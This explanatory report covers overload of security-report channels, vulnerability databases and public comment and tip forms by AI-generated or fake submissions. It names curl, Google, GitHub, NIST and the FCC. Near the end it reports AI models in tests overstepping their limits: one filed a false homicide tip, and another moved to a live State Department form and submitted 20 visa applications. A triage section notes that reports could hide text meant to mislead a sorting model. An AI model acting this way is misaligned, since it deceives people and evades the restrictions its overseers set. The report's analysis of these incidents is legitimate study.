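He is equally opposed to ignoring reports just because AI helped write them. A real vulnerability leaves users exposed no matter who or what found it, and some maintainers have contracts to supply customers with secure versions of curl. The team has instead raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. It now classes more reports as ordinary bugs, which still need fixing but do not need a CVE number or an advisory. This saves some work but lowers the confirmed rate, so the figures from late 2026 are not strictly comparable with those from the spring.

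### Closing the channel for July

On June 24, curl released a version that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. A week later it stopped accepting vulnerability reports, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg had announced the closure in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). HackerOne submissions would stop on July 1 and resume on August 3, and the team would ignore reports sent by email. The closure was meant to give the maintainers a rest, and the project delayed its next release by two weeks so that they could deal with whatever had piled up.

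Closing the channel delays every report, including serious ones. A commenter on the Privacy Guides forum, in *Curl summer of bliss (curl will not process security vulnerabilities in July)* (2026), objected that curl had told attackers when to look for flaws by announcing the closure two weeks ahead. The managers of the CVE system also reminded Stenberg that curl, which issues its own CVE numbers, must respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. He replied that the organisation above curl in the system could issue a number in an emergency.

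No emergency came up during the month. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg reported that the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to work they had neglected. As far as he knew, only one vulnerability report reached him that month, and he ignored it. No new customers bought support contracts to keep their access, which he took to mean that companies were not worried. It is unknown whether attackers took advantage of the month, though he would be surprised if they had.

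The team had feared a rush of delayed reports in August. The first arrived 30 minutes after the channel reopened, but only seven came that week, and one identified a low-severity vulnerability. The August issues of *Daniel's week* describe a fairly low rate until the middle of the month. Other security teams that Stenberg belonged to had kept accepting reports in July and saw little slowdown, so the closure may have reduced the number of reports for a few weeks afterwards. Some researchers may have turned to other projects or forgotten to come back.

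Closing the channel gave the maintainers the rest they needed, but it could not reduce the number of flaws people were able to find. By early September the team again had a long queue of reports, mostly from the security company Aisle, and had to stop assessing them for several days to prepare a release.

Curl was also lucky that the flaw it rated high, its first since 2023, was not reported during the closure. Someone reported it after the September release, and the team moved the next release from the end of October to October 14 to fix it (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). If an outside researcher had found the same flaw on July 1, the report would have waited 33 days before anyone at curl agreed to read it. A project that closes its channel could lower this risk by keeping one route open for flaws that look serious. However, someone would have to check that route,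 and senders who always claim the highest severity would soon fill it.

### Handling minor flaws in public

The October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, but reports kept arriving, at about ten a day over one weekend and the days after it. Stenberg spent most of the week sorting them. According to the October 24 newsletter, 13 confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting publication. AI had also increased the volume of code contributions, and the project had begun limiting each person to two open proposals at a time.

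The security team then decided to stop keeping most reports secret. Since October 26, people have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws on curl's public issue tracker. Only those rated high or critical stay private on HackerOne. Reporters who are unsure can still start there, and the team tells them which route to take. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team had quickly judged more than 90% of submissions in recent years to be below high severity.

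He hoped that more people would share the work by commenting on how serious a flaw was, checking the fix or helping with the advisory, though he did not expect each report to take less work overall. Whenever curl announced a set of fixes, researchers with AI tools had been searching them for similar mistakes. If the fixes were public from the start, those researchers could find such mistakes before the release.

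*Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) describes the procedure. A maintainer labels each new report as awaiting assessment, then changes the label to none, low or medium. Anyone can object, and the team will reconsider if the argument is convincing. This also protects against suppression, because outsiders can see a report that the team has wrongly dismissed.

The main drawback is that attackers can read the reports too. Under the old procedure, curl already put fixes for minor vulnerabilities into its public code before a release, but it didn't label them as security fixes, so attackers had to work out which changes fixed vulnerabilities. Now they can read an explanation, often before a fix exists. Most users learn about the flaw later, perhaps by several weeks, because curl sends the details to the CVE database only when it releases the corrected version. Automated security scanners rely on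 that database, so a company that depends on them gets its warning after anyone who watches the issue tracker.

A reporter might also underestimate a serious flaw and post it publicly. Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because, in his experience, researchers almost never understate a problem. But attackers can sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and a reporter who has found only one of them would have no reason to keep it private.

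There is little evidence yet on whether publication has reduced the team's workload. Three weeks after the change, Stenberg was still asking for outside help, and he credited curl's own maintainers with assessing the largest batch of reports.

### Anthropic's 45 claimed vulnerabilities

That batch came from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to search important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. A curl maintainer had signed the project up at the end of October. On November 5, the team received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 rated low. The attached files also described 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg split the claimed vulnerabilities into separate public reports and posted them over several days so that his colleagues would not get them all at once.

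In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), he gave the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases. It was much less reliable at deciding which were vulnerabilities, even allowing for curl's stricter standard. It gave nearly every finding the same severity rating, so the ratings would not have helped the team choose what to read first. One finding was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

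An earlier search had a similar result. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl's code and reported 22 issues. As of the June 12 newsletter, the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

Many of the scanner's findings came with a suggested fix. A few of these fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. By November 18, the team had not dealt with 11 of the reported bugs. Few were urgent, since most were problems no user had ever run into.

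Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial. Leaving would stop the emails, but he thought other people with similar tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately. The team would then have received reports from many senders, including duplicates, with no single organisation it could ask to send fewer at a time.

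## How Google, GitHub and the US vulnerability database limited their workload

Google and GitHub can afford to hire more people to read reports, which curl's seven-person security team cannot easily do. In 2026, both still chose to limit the reports they received. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) continued to list every vulnerability sent to it but stopped trying to analyse them all.

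### Google's pause on product vulnerabilities

In August 2022, Google began paying outsiders to report flaws in the open-source software it publishes, such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting reports of "product vulnerabilities" through this programme. The rules define these as design or implementation faults that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data in software built with Google's code (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions" and said that the vast majority were not valid.

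Several routes stayed open:

- Google still accepts supply-chain reports, for example about leaked credentials that would let an attacker publish a tampered package in Google's name.
- It will still assess any report that it received before October 1.
- Its separate Cloud programme may accept product vulnerabilities in some open-source code that affects Google Cloud.
- Its Patch Rewards Program pays people who improve the security of its open-source projects.

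*Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) describes the suspension as lasting until 2027. But Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of that year, so the pause could last longer. By early December, Google had not announced that the program would resume.

Google kept the supply-chain part of the programme, where a missed report could do the most damage because one tampered package can reach everyone who installs it. Its earlier rewards for flagship projects reflected this, ranging from $500 to $7,500 for a product vulnerability and reaching up to $31,337 for a supply-chain compromise. Supply-chain reports may also be easier to check. A reviewer can quickly test whether a leaked credential works, but may need hours to work out whether an attacker could use a fault in a programming library.

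Google's complaint about invalid reports seems to conflict with curl's experience, because by October most of the reports curl received were accurate. The difference may be because Google was still paying for reports and curl was not, or the two may count invalid reports differently. *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (CSO Online, 2026) reports that when Google tightened the programme's rules in March, it complained of both invented details and bugs with little effect on security. Google could therefore count an accurate report of a harmless bug as invalid. Without a breakdown of the rejections, outsiders can't tell how many of the reports were false.

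For some projects, the March rules required stronger proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. The pause came about six months later, so the requirement evidently did not reduce the work enough. This may be because it covered only some projects, or because reviewers still had to check the proof people sent.

Too few engineers and maintainers knew the code well enough to judge the reports, and a larger reward budget does not provide more of them. A lack of reward money probably did not cause the pause. Google paid a record $17.1 million across its bounty programmes in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

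HackerOne had already paused submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund to reward people who find flaws in open-source software. CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026) reports that the programme had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to fixing them. AI has made flaws much easier to find, so a sponsor would now probably improve security more by paying for repairs.

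### GitHub's public and VIP tiers

GitHub kept its bounty open to everyone but changed what it pays. GitHub (2026) announced in July that its queue was growing and that it wanted to reduce "noise". Reports sent on or after July 27 fall under either a public programme or a permanent, invitation-only VIP programme. VIP researchers are paid more, get faster replies and work more closely with GitHub's security engineers.

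A researcher qualifies for the VIP programme with enough findings at any one severity level. The last column below shows the number of findings required at each level multiplied by the new public payout.

| Severity | Public payout | VIP payout | Findings needed to qualify | Public earnings from those findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 | $1,750 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 | $8,000 |
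| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 | $10,000 |

Before the change, a critical finding earned any researcher $20,000 to $30,000 or more. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that, by its calculation, public payouts fell by at least half at every level. GitHub told researchers, "You earn more by submitting better." Seven minor findings qualify a researcher for the same promotion as one critical finding, which does not fit this principle very well. But all seven must be genuine, so people who send many false reports gain nothing from this rule.

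GitHub also introduced a "signal" requirement on the public programme. Signal is a score that HackerOne, which hosts the programme, gives researchers based on how their earlier reports turned out. Researchers below the required score may send up to four reports at first while they build a record.

Four attempts should be enough for an expert who has found one serious flaw and has never used HackerOne, but a beginner could use all four on honest mistakes before finding a real flaw. Seven low-severity findings would not qualify the beginner for the VIP programme unless they first raised their score, although four medium-severity findings would be enough.

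The limit applies to each account, so a sender could get around it by opening more accounts, as people could with curl's bans. If HackerOne did not notice that the accounts belonged together, a sender with 50 new accounts could submit 200 reports before reaching the limit on all of them. Opening those accounts takes extra effort, so the rule should deter careless senders much better than determined attackers.

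The new payouts are harder to defend for rare, serious discoveries. A first-time reporter with a critical flaw receives $10,000, while a VIP receives at least three times as much for the same information. GitHub can add a bonus, but the reporter can't count on one. The lower payout gives first-time reporters less reason to report the flaw to GitHub instead of selling it to someone else.

### Automated triage

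HackerOne's signal score is a simple form of automated triage, because it limits some reports based on who sent them, before anyone reads them. Other tools examine the report itself. They can look for earlier reports of the same flaw, run the reporter's reproducer in an isolated copy of the product, estimate severity and choose a team to handle the case.

Google has moved towards the second of these checks. In its revised programmes, it prefers a short report with a reproducer and the files needed to validate the problem. Security Affairs reports that Google's own tools can now explain a bug and suggest a fix, so a long explanation from the reporter's chatbot is of little use. A working reproducer is much harder to fake than a convincing description, but it doesn't show how serious the fault is, and assessing that was the slow part for curl.

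Published error rates for triage tools are hard to find. GitHub did not estimate in its announcement how many genuine reports its threshold will keep out. Curl's maintainers and Liu and colleagues documented mistakes in AI-written reports, which suggests that people should still check the output of triage tools. However, a tool that sorts reports could be more or less accurate than one that writes them.

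A platform should publish the share of genuine reports that its tool rejects, with separate figures for serious flaws, new kinds of flaw and first-time reporters. A single error rate is not enough. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 reports, ten of which describe a serious and unfamiliar kind of flaw. If it wrongly rejects five of those ten and makes ten mistakes among the rest, its overall error rate is only 1.5%, even though it has rejected half of the most important reports.

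Strangers write the reports, so an attacker could include text that misleads a language model into promoting junk or dismissing a genuine report. The model should not be able to close a case without a person's approval or open confidential reports that it doesn't need. It can still save time by suggesting the order in which to read the reports. If the queue is short enough for someone to reach the end, a person will eventually see any report that the model ranks too low.

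### What the vulnerability database stopped doing

The NVD receives vulnerabilities that already have a CVE number. It copies new records within about an hour, and its analysts then "enrich" them with severity scores and the affected product versions (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Before enrichment, a record might contain little more than a number and a sentence about a fault in some library. The product list lets a company's security software check whether the company has installed an affected version, and the severity score helps staff decide what to repair first.

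The standards agency NIST runs the US vulnerability database and used to try to enrich every entry. NIST (2026) announced in April that it could no longer keep up. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Staff enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier.

Since April 15, NIST has given priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and flaws in software that the federal government uses or defines as critical. It still lists all other flaws, but as "lowest priority", with no date for enrichment. It also moved its backlog of unenriched entries, which had built up since early 2024, into a category called "Not Scheduled" if they were published before March 1, 2026. None of these entries is in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities,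 because NIST had always dealt with those first.

Given the growth since then, NIST probably could not have kept the old policy. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported that more than 67,000 CVEs had appeared by mid-September and that 96,000 were forecast for the whole year. On November 18, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total had already passed 100,000. If the two counts use the same method, the monthly rate roughly doubled in the autumn. If NIST enriched another 42,000 entries, it would cover only about two in five of the year's total so far.

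A user can lose three things under the new policy:

- A low-priority entry may have no product list from NIST, so a security scanner that relies on the list could miss the flaw.
- NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that assigned the CVE number has supplied one.
- NIST re-analyses an enriched entry that has since changed only if it knows that the change materially affects its analysis.

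The second loss removes a check on suppression, because NIST's score used to provide an independent opinion. Many software companies assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products, and one that wants to avoid bad publicity could give a serious flaw a low score. Abdullahi recommends that companies also consider whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, which of their systems are exposed and how much damage an attack would do. That makes the score less important, but a company can't judge its exposure if it doesn't know that its software is affected, so the missing product list is probably the more serious problem for many users.

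Anyone can email nvd@nist.gov to ask NIST to enrich a low-priority entry, provide a separate score or re-analyse a changed entry. NIST reviews enrichment requests and schedules the work as resources allow, without promising a deadline. This helps manufacturers and researchers who already know that an entry matters, but it does much less for a small company whose scanner has failed to flag the entry, because that company has no reason to write.

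NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss high-impact flaws. A fault in specialised hospital software, for example, might affect few organisations but endanger patients in each. The entry should move up the list if attackers start to exploit the fault, but that would be too late to warn the first victims.

In August, NIST asked the public 30 questions about modernising the database, including how to use AI and automation. The following month CISA, which funds the CVE programme, published a plan for better CVE records (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*). If the organisations that assign CVE numbers also supplied accurate product lists, NIST would have less to add. Those organisations usually know the software better than NIST, but some have a reason to play down its faults.

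### The CVE funding scare of 2025

A shortage of analysts leaves CVE records without details, and in 2025 a lack of funding nearly stopped the catalogue from adding records at all. On April 15, MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme for the US government, warned that its contract would expire the next day. Existing records would stay online, but MITRE would add no new ones, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). The contract was worth about $40 million the year before.

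During a lapse, researchers could still have reported flaws to software makers. But security teams and their tools use CVE numbers to match warnings about the same flaw, as Recorded Future did when it compared the US and Chinese databases. A lapse could therefore have made other channels less useful.

CISA extended the contract by 11 months that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports. Some members of the programme's board had meanwhile announced plans for an independent CVE Foundation, saying that board members had long worried about the neutrality and sustainability of a global resource with a single government sponsor.

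The CVE programme is no longer in immediate danger of losing its funding. The CVE Board (2026) recorded in its January minutes that there would be no "funding cliff" in March, when the extension was due to end. CISA and MITRE then renegotiated the contract, and sources told CSO Online (*CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, 2026) that the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget. It previously competed with other projects for leftover money.

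Outsiders cannot check how secure this arrangement is, because the contract is secret. A board member has repeatedly asked to see it, and MITRE has refused, citing legal protections. The board mostly advises, and MITRE makes the final decisions. The US government is still the only funder, so a future administration could presumably cut the budget.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes shared international funding and governance. CISA has argued that it should keep leading the programme because private organisations have conflicts of interest and put shareholders before national security. The CVE Foundation is a non-profit with no shareholders, but the objection would still partly apply if the foundation depended on donations from companies whose flaws it had to list. If several governments paid fixed shares instead, that conflict would be avoided and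 it would be harder for any one of them to stop the work.

A second catalogue would also help if it could operate without the first. The EU's cybersecurity agency has launched its own identification system, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the EU database is built on CVE numbers. The security firm VulnCheck took a more modest precaution by reserving blocks of CVE numbers to assign if the programme faltered.

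### Whom the rules exclude

The rules at Google, GitHub and NIST put different people at a disadvantage.

| Rule | Newcomers | Reporters without a good record | Rare but serious problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pause | Excluded if they report a product vulnerability | Excluded in the same way, as are experts | Excluded unless another Google programme covers them |
| GitHub's signal requirement | Up to four initial reports | Few or no reports left once they have used those | No special route for a reporter who has reached the limit |
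| GitHub's public payouts | A third of the VIP rate or less | The same low rate | Full VIP rate only for established researchers |
| NIST's priorities | No effect | No effect | Listed, but perhaps without a score or product list |

Google's rule treats everyone equally, but it is the bluntest of these measures because it stops even a researcher with a long record of excellent work and conclusive proof from reporting a serious fault in Go through the programme. GitHub's requirement would let that researcher report, but it is a poor model for a channel that depends on ordinary users. Someone who happens to see an AI model do something dangerous probably has no record on a bounty platform and no plan to build one.

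NIST judges the flaw and the software, regardless of who found the flaw, and keeps even low-priority entries public, so outsiders can notice a mistake and ask for a review. People blocked by GitHub's threshold have no public entry to point to, and neither GitHub nor anyone else can easily count the reports they never sent.

NIST could also measure how often it wrongly gives entries low priority by fully analysing a random sample of them. A sample of 500 a year would take a little over 1% of the effort it made in 2025. If ten of the 500 proved serious enough to deserve priority, about 2% of all low-priority entries probably would too. The sample would correct the priority of only those ten, but NIST could look at what they had in common and change its criteria to catch more of the others.

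## Fake and automated submissions to government forms

Google can suspend part of a bounty programme, and GitHub can limit reports from people without a good record, but a government agency that asks the public for comments or tips usually has to let anyone write in, often without checking who they are. Comments on proposed rules show what happens when an open form receives millions of submissions, although they are not incident reports. Tip forms are closer to the public portals for reporting AI incidents, and protesters have flooded several tip forms.

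### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, asked for comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules. These rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or from charging companies more for faster speeds. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and in May 2021 the New York Attorney General's office reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

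Most of the fakes came from two sources on opposite sides of the argument. Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, ran a $4.2 million campaign for repeal. According to the office's account, quoted in Common Dreams (2021), the campaign hired marketing companies to sign people up by offering gift cards and sweepstakes entries, but nearly all of these companies made up the responses. On the other side, a college student in California used software to send about 7.7 million comments under invented names, a figure that also appears in The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

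The shares below assume a total of exactly 22 million.

| Source | Comments | Position on repeal | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry campaign | 8.5 million | For | 39% |
| One student's software | 7.7 million | Against | 35% |
| Other fake comments | 1.6 million | Against | 7% |
| Not identified as fake | 4.2 million | Mixed | 19% |

By chance, the fake comments on the two sides nearly cancelled each other out, but nobody knew this when the FCC voted for repeal in December 2017. The industry campaign paid about 50 cents per comment, while the student probably paid far less and produced almost as many.

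Three of the marketing companies, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, paid $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. The broadband companies paid nothing, because the attorney general's office found no evidence that they knew of the fraud. The penalties may make marketing companies more careful, but they came more than three years after the vote.

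The FCC had also mistaken a flood of genuine comments for an attack. On May 7, 2017, the comedian John Oliver urged his television viewers to write to the agency in support of the rules, and its comment system slowed badly that night. The next day the FCC's chief information officer blamed denial-of-service attacks, and the agency later repeated the claim to members of Congress. In August 2018 the FCC's inspector general reported finding no evidence of an attack and attributed the slowdown to a surge of visitors after Oliver's programme and weaknesses in the system's design.

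An agency will try to block traffic if it believes it is under attack, but will add capacity if it knows the cause is a surge of public interest. If the FCC had acted on its first explanation and blocked the visitors, it would have shut out the people it had asked to comment.

### Counting only unique comments

In November 2017 the data scientist Jeff Kao analyzed public comments on the US Federal Communications Commission's proposal to repeal net neutrality rules. To find out what people who had written their own comments thought, Kao removed exact copies and used software to group the rest by similarity. Kao found at least 1.3 million comments supporting repeal that someone had built from a single template by choosing among synonyms for each phrase. The comments made the same points in the same order, but the wording varied enough that they looked like the work of different people when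 read one at a time.

After Kao set aside the copies and templates, fewer than 800,000 comments remained. Kao read a random sample of 1,000 of these and found only three that clearly supported repeal.

The result is strong evidence about people who wrote their own comments, but weaker evidence about the public, since few people write to a regulator. The method also discards many genuine participants. The Attorney General's office identified all but about 4.2 million comments as fake, and that remainder is more than five times the size of Kao's final group. Many of the 4.2 million that Kao excluded probably came from people who had signed a form letter because they agreed with it.

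Whether that matters depends on what the agency wants to learn. If it wants arguments, it needs to read a form letter only once, however many people signed it. If it also wants to know how much support each side has, it should keep the number of signatures and try to check them separately. Deleting the copies would treat an honest petition the same way as the student's software.

### Comments written by a language model

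Removing duplicates works only if the sender has reused text, as nearly all the 2017 campaigns did. Weiss notes in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that 96% of the FCC comments were recognisable as the product of search-and-replace. Language models can avoid reusing text by writing each comment from scratch.

In October 2019, Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, wrote a program that generated 1,001 comments and submitted them to a federal website. The site was collecting comments on Idaho's request for federal approval to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019) gives the total number of comments as 1,810, so the program had written 55% of them. The site blocked one of the internet addresses the program was using, but comments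 from the others kept getting through. Weiss then withdrew all 1,001 so that they would not affect the decision.

Weiss also showed 26 comments to 108 people who had passed a test of their ability to spot machine-written text. They identified the author correctly 49% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

The experiment used GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models, so readers are unlikely to do better today. Even a reliable detector of AI-written text would not solve the problem, because many people now use chatbots to write their own letters. It would flag a real resident's complaint that a chatbot had tidied up, as well as fake complaints that a company had submitted under invented names.

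Removing duplicates can even do harm when someone uses AI to vary the wording of fake comments. Suppose 20,000 people sign the same form letter, while a company on the other side uses a model to write 20,000 different letters in other people's names without their knowledge. Removing duplicates would leave one letter from the real people and 20,000 from the company.

### The Southern California air rules

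In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. The agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing them, which its spokesperson told Canary Media was "an unusually high number". The board then rejected the rules seven to five.

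A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which Government Technology republished, traced those comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Public records and the agency's staff confirmed the link. A public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick.

Planning Magazine is more cautious about the role of AI, writing that the platform "may have helped generate" the emails, but it also states that they swayed the board. They could have, since two members voting differently would have changed the result. But the vote alone does not show the members' reasons, and some may have opposed the rules before any emails arrived.

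It is also unclear how many of the comments were fake. A resident who asks a campaign's software to write a letter has expressed a real opinion, much like someone who signs a form letter, but a resident whose name the campaign used without asking has not. It is impossible to tell which happened from the letter's text or from knowing which company generated it. Environmental and public health groups have asked state and local officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was faked.

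An agency can test for this kind of fraud by contacting a random sample of the named senders. If a campaign had used 5% of its names without permission, a sample of 100 people would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Some people would not reply, and those who did might not be typical, so the check is better at detecting fraud than at measuring its extent. It would work less well against invented people like the student's, who cannot deny sending a submission, although many undeliverable messages would be a warning sign.

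The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, recommends systems that verify human activity, as long as they protect privacy and remain accessible to people with disabilities. It also wants agencies to have clear authority to disregard submissions shown to have come fraudulently from bots. Requiring proof is important because an agency that could discard submissions it only suspected were automated could also discard its critics. The FCC's false report of a cyberattack shows how easily an agency might suspect the wrong people.

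The Brennan Center also proposes surveying people known to be affected, such as those who use a public service. A survey measures opinion much better than an open form because the agency chooses whom to ask, so a campaign can't add people to the sample by sending more letters. The form would still be useful for collecting arguments, and there would be less reason to flood it if nobody treated the number of submissions as a vote.

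### Tip forms flooded in protest

The fake comments of 2017 were meant to pass as genuine, but people who flood a tip form in protest often want publicity because it brings in more participants.

In March 2023 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, opened an online form for complaints about gender transition treatment. His office presented it as a way to learn about harm to patients. Opponents thought it would encourage people to inform on transgender patients and their doctors. They shared the link on social media and used the form to submit film scripts, fan fiction and made-up stories. By late April the form was offline. Press coverage described what people had sent but gave no reliable count of the submissions.

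In May 2024, Utah's state auditor, John Dougall, opened a form for complaints about public bodies that failed to comply with a new state law. The law, which required the form, restricts transgender people's use of bathrooms and changing rooms in government-owned buildings. Supporters said it protected women's privacy, while opponents said it discriminated against transgender people and exposed them to harassment. Opponents shared the link to the form online. The Associated Press reported that more than 10,000 submissions arrived in about a week and that none seemed legitimate to Dougall.

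Dougall kept the form open and had staff sort the complaints. Staff could dismiss obvious nonsense at a glance, but complaints that described plausible events with false names or locations looked credible at first and took much longer to sort. Ordinary people wrote these credible-looking complaints without much effort, and a language model could produce far more of them.

When Missouri's form went offline, people with genuine complaints could no longer use it. People in Utah could still submit complaints, but a genuine one would have been mixed in with thousands of others. Dougall's finding that none seemed legitimate could mean that nobody had a genuine complaint that week, or that staff missed one because they had seen so many false ones. The number of submissions does not help determine which explanation is right.

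### Looking for one true report

Fake submissions can disable a tip line much more easily than a consultation. An agency running a consultation only has to remove enough fakes to see what the remaining submissions have in common, while a tip line may need to find a single true report.

Kao's sample of 1,000 comments was enough to give a clear picture of nearly 800,000. But if a tip line received 10,000 false reports and one true one, staff who read a random 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of finding the true one. At three minutes per report, one person would need about 500 hours to read them all, or more than 12 working weeks.

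A consultation also has a closing date, and the agency can take months to analyse the comments before it decides. A report that an AI system is giving patients dangerous advice would lose much of its value during a delay like that.

The difference is smaller when a single comment contains something nobody else has noticed. An engineer might point out that a proposed safety rule relies on a faulty calculation. An estimate of public opinion would not reveal the error, and an agency that read only a sample of comments would probably miss it. Consultations therefore need a way to find unusual comments as well as common ones. Software that groups similar comments can help, since the comments that fit no group are a sensible place to start reading.

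Tip lines can use the same software, but it should group matching reports and show how many there are, without deleting any. Staff can safely set aside 3,000 copies of a film script after looking at one. However, two strangers who describe the same dangerous event may also send very similar reports, and their agreement makes both more believable.

None of this helps much against thousands of different, plausible tips, because staff then have to check the facts. A form can make this quicker by asking for a detail that a computer can compare with existing records, such as a building's reference number or the time of a transaction. People who invent a report will often get such details wrong. But a frightened or hurried witness may not have them, so a missing detail is a better reason to read the report later than to reject it.

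### Forms that AI models submitted by mistake

Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had submitted forms on real government websites during tests, although nobody had asked them to deceive or overload anyone. One of the forms was the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Anthropic had asked the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or use accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not banned it from submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. It left the name and contact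 fields empty.

A false tip submitted by Anthropic's Claude never reached investigators because the website had marked it as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Published accounts do not explain why. If the filter rejected the tip because its contact fields were empty, it might also block real witnesses who are afraid to give their names. The site kept the tip, so the police could find it when Anthropic told them about it in October. If the filter had deleted everything it rejected, they could not have checked what the model had sent or looked for genuine tips among the spam.

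The visa applications came from a different test. According to Hoefer, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one was filed in May and 19 in August, all for non-immigrant visas. The department processed none of them, and a department official said that its systems were never compromised.

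The White House task force called this and the other incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Fraud normally involves an intention to deceive, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at Anthropic wanted the applications submitted. The company attributes most of the incidents it disclosed to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. Switching to the live form when the practice form failed fits that description well. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. It does not name the agencies involved, partly at their request.

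Some defences against floods have little effect on a model that is trying to finish a test. Ending rewards for reports, as curl did, does not remove the model's motive, and it has no money to pay a fine, though the threat of one may make its developer more careful. Limits on how many forms one sender can submit work whatever the motive. So does a final step that asks the sender to confirm the application through a separate message, as long as the model does not control the account that receives it.

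Developers are better placed to prevent these mistakes than the agencies that receive the forms. They can run the test on a network with no connection to the real site, so that a broken practice form ends the test. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also says it has built tools that, when tested, blocked every case it described. But the company designed the tools after seeing those cases, so the test provides little evidence about whether they would block new kinds of mistakes.

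Twenty applications are easy to handle, but developers often run the same test many times. If a test ran 100,000 times and one run in 100 accidentally reached the live site, the agency would receive 1,000 false applications. Its staff would have no obvious way to tell that the applications came from a faulty test, and might reasonably conclude that someone was attacking them.

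## Fabricated posts and false complaints on social platforms

People who flood a government form usually want to influence or obstruct the agency that runs it. On social platforms, governments and political groups have also used floods against other users. Some post masses of irrelevant material so that fewer people notice a protest, and others file false complaints to get a critic's account removed.

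### Fabricated posts in China

In December 2014, an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 470,000 people. In many of the emails, government workers reported social media posts they had written on instructions while posing as ordinary citizens. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 of these posts for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017).

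King and colleagues read a random sample of 200 posts and found none that argued with the government's critics or taunted foreign countries, although journalists and scholars had mostly assumed that such writers argued with critics. The researchers estimated that about 80% of the full set was "cheerleading", such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary heroes. Nearly all the writers worked in government offices, and the emails contained no evidence of the rumoured fee per post that gave them the name "50 cent party".

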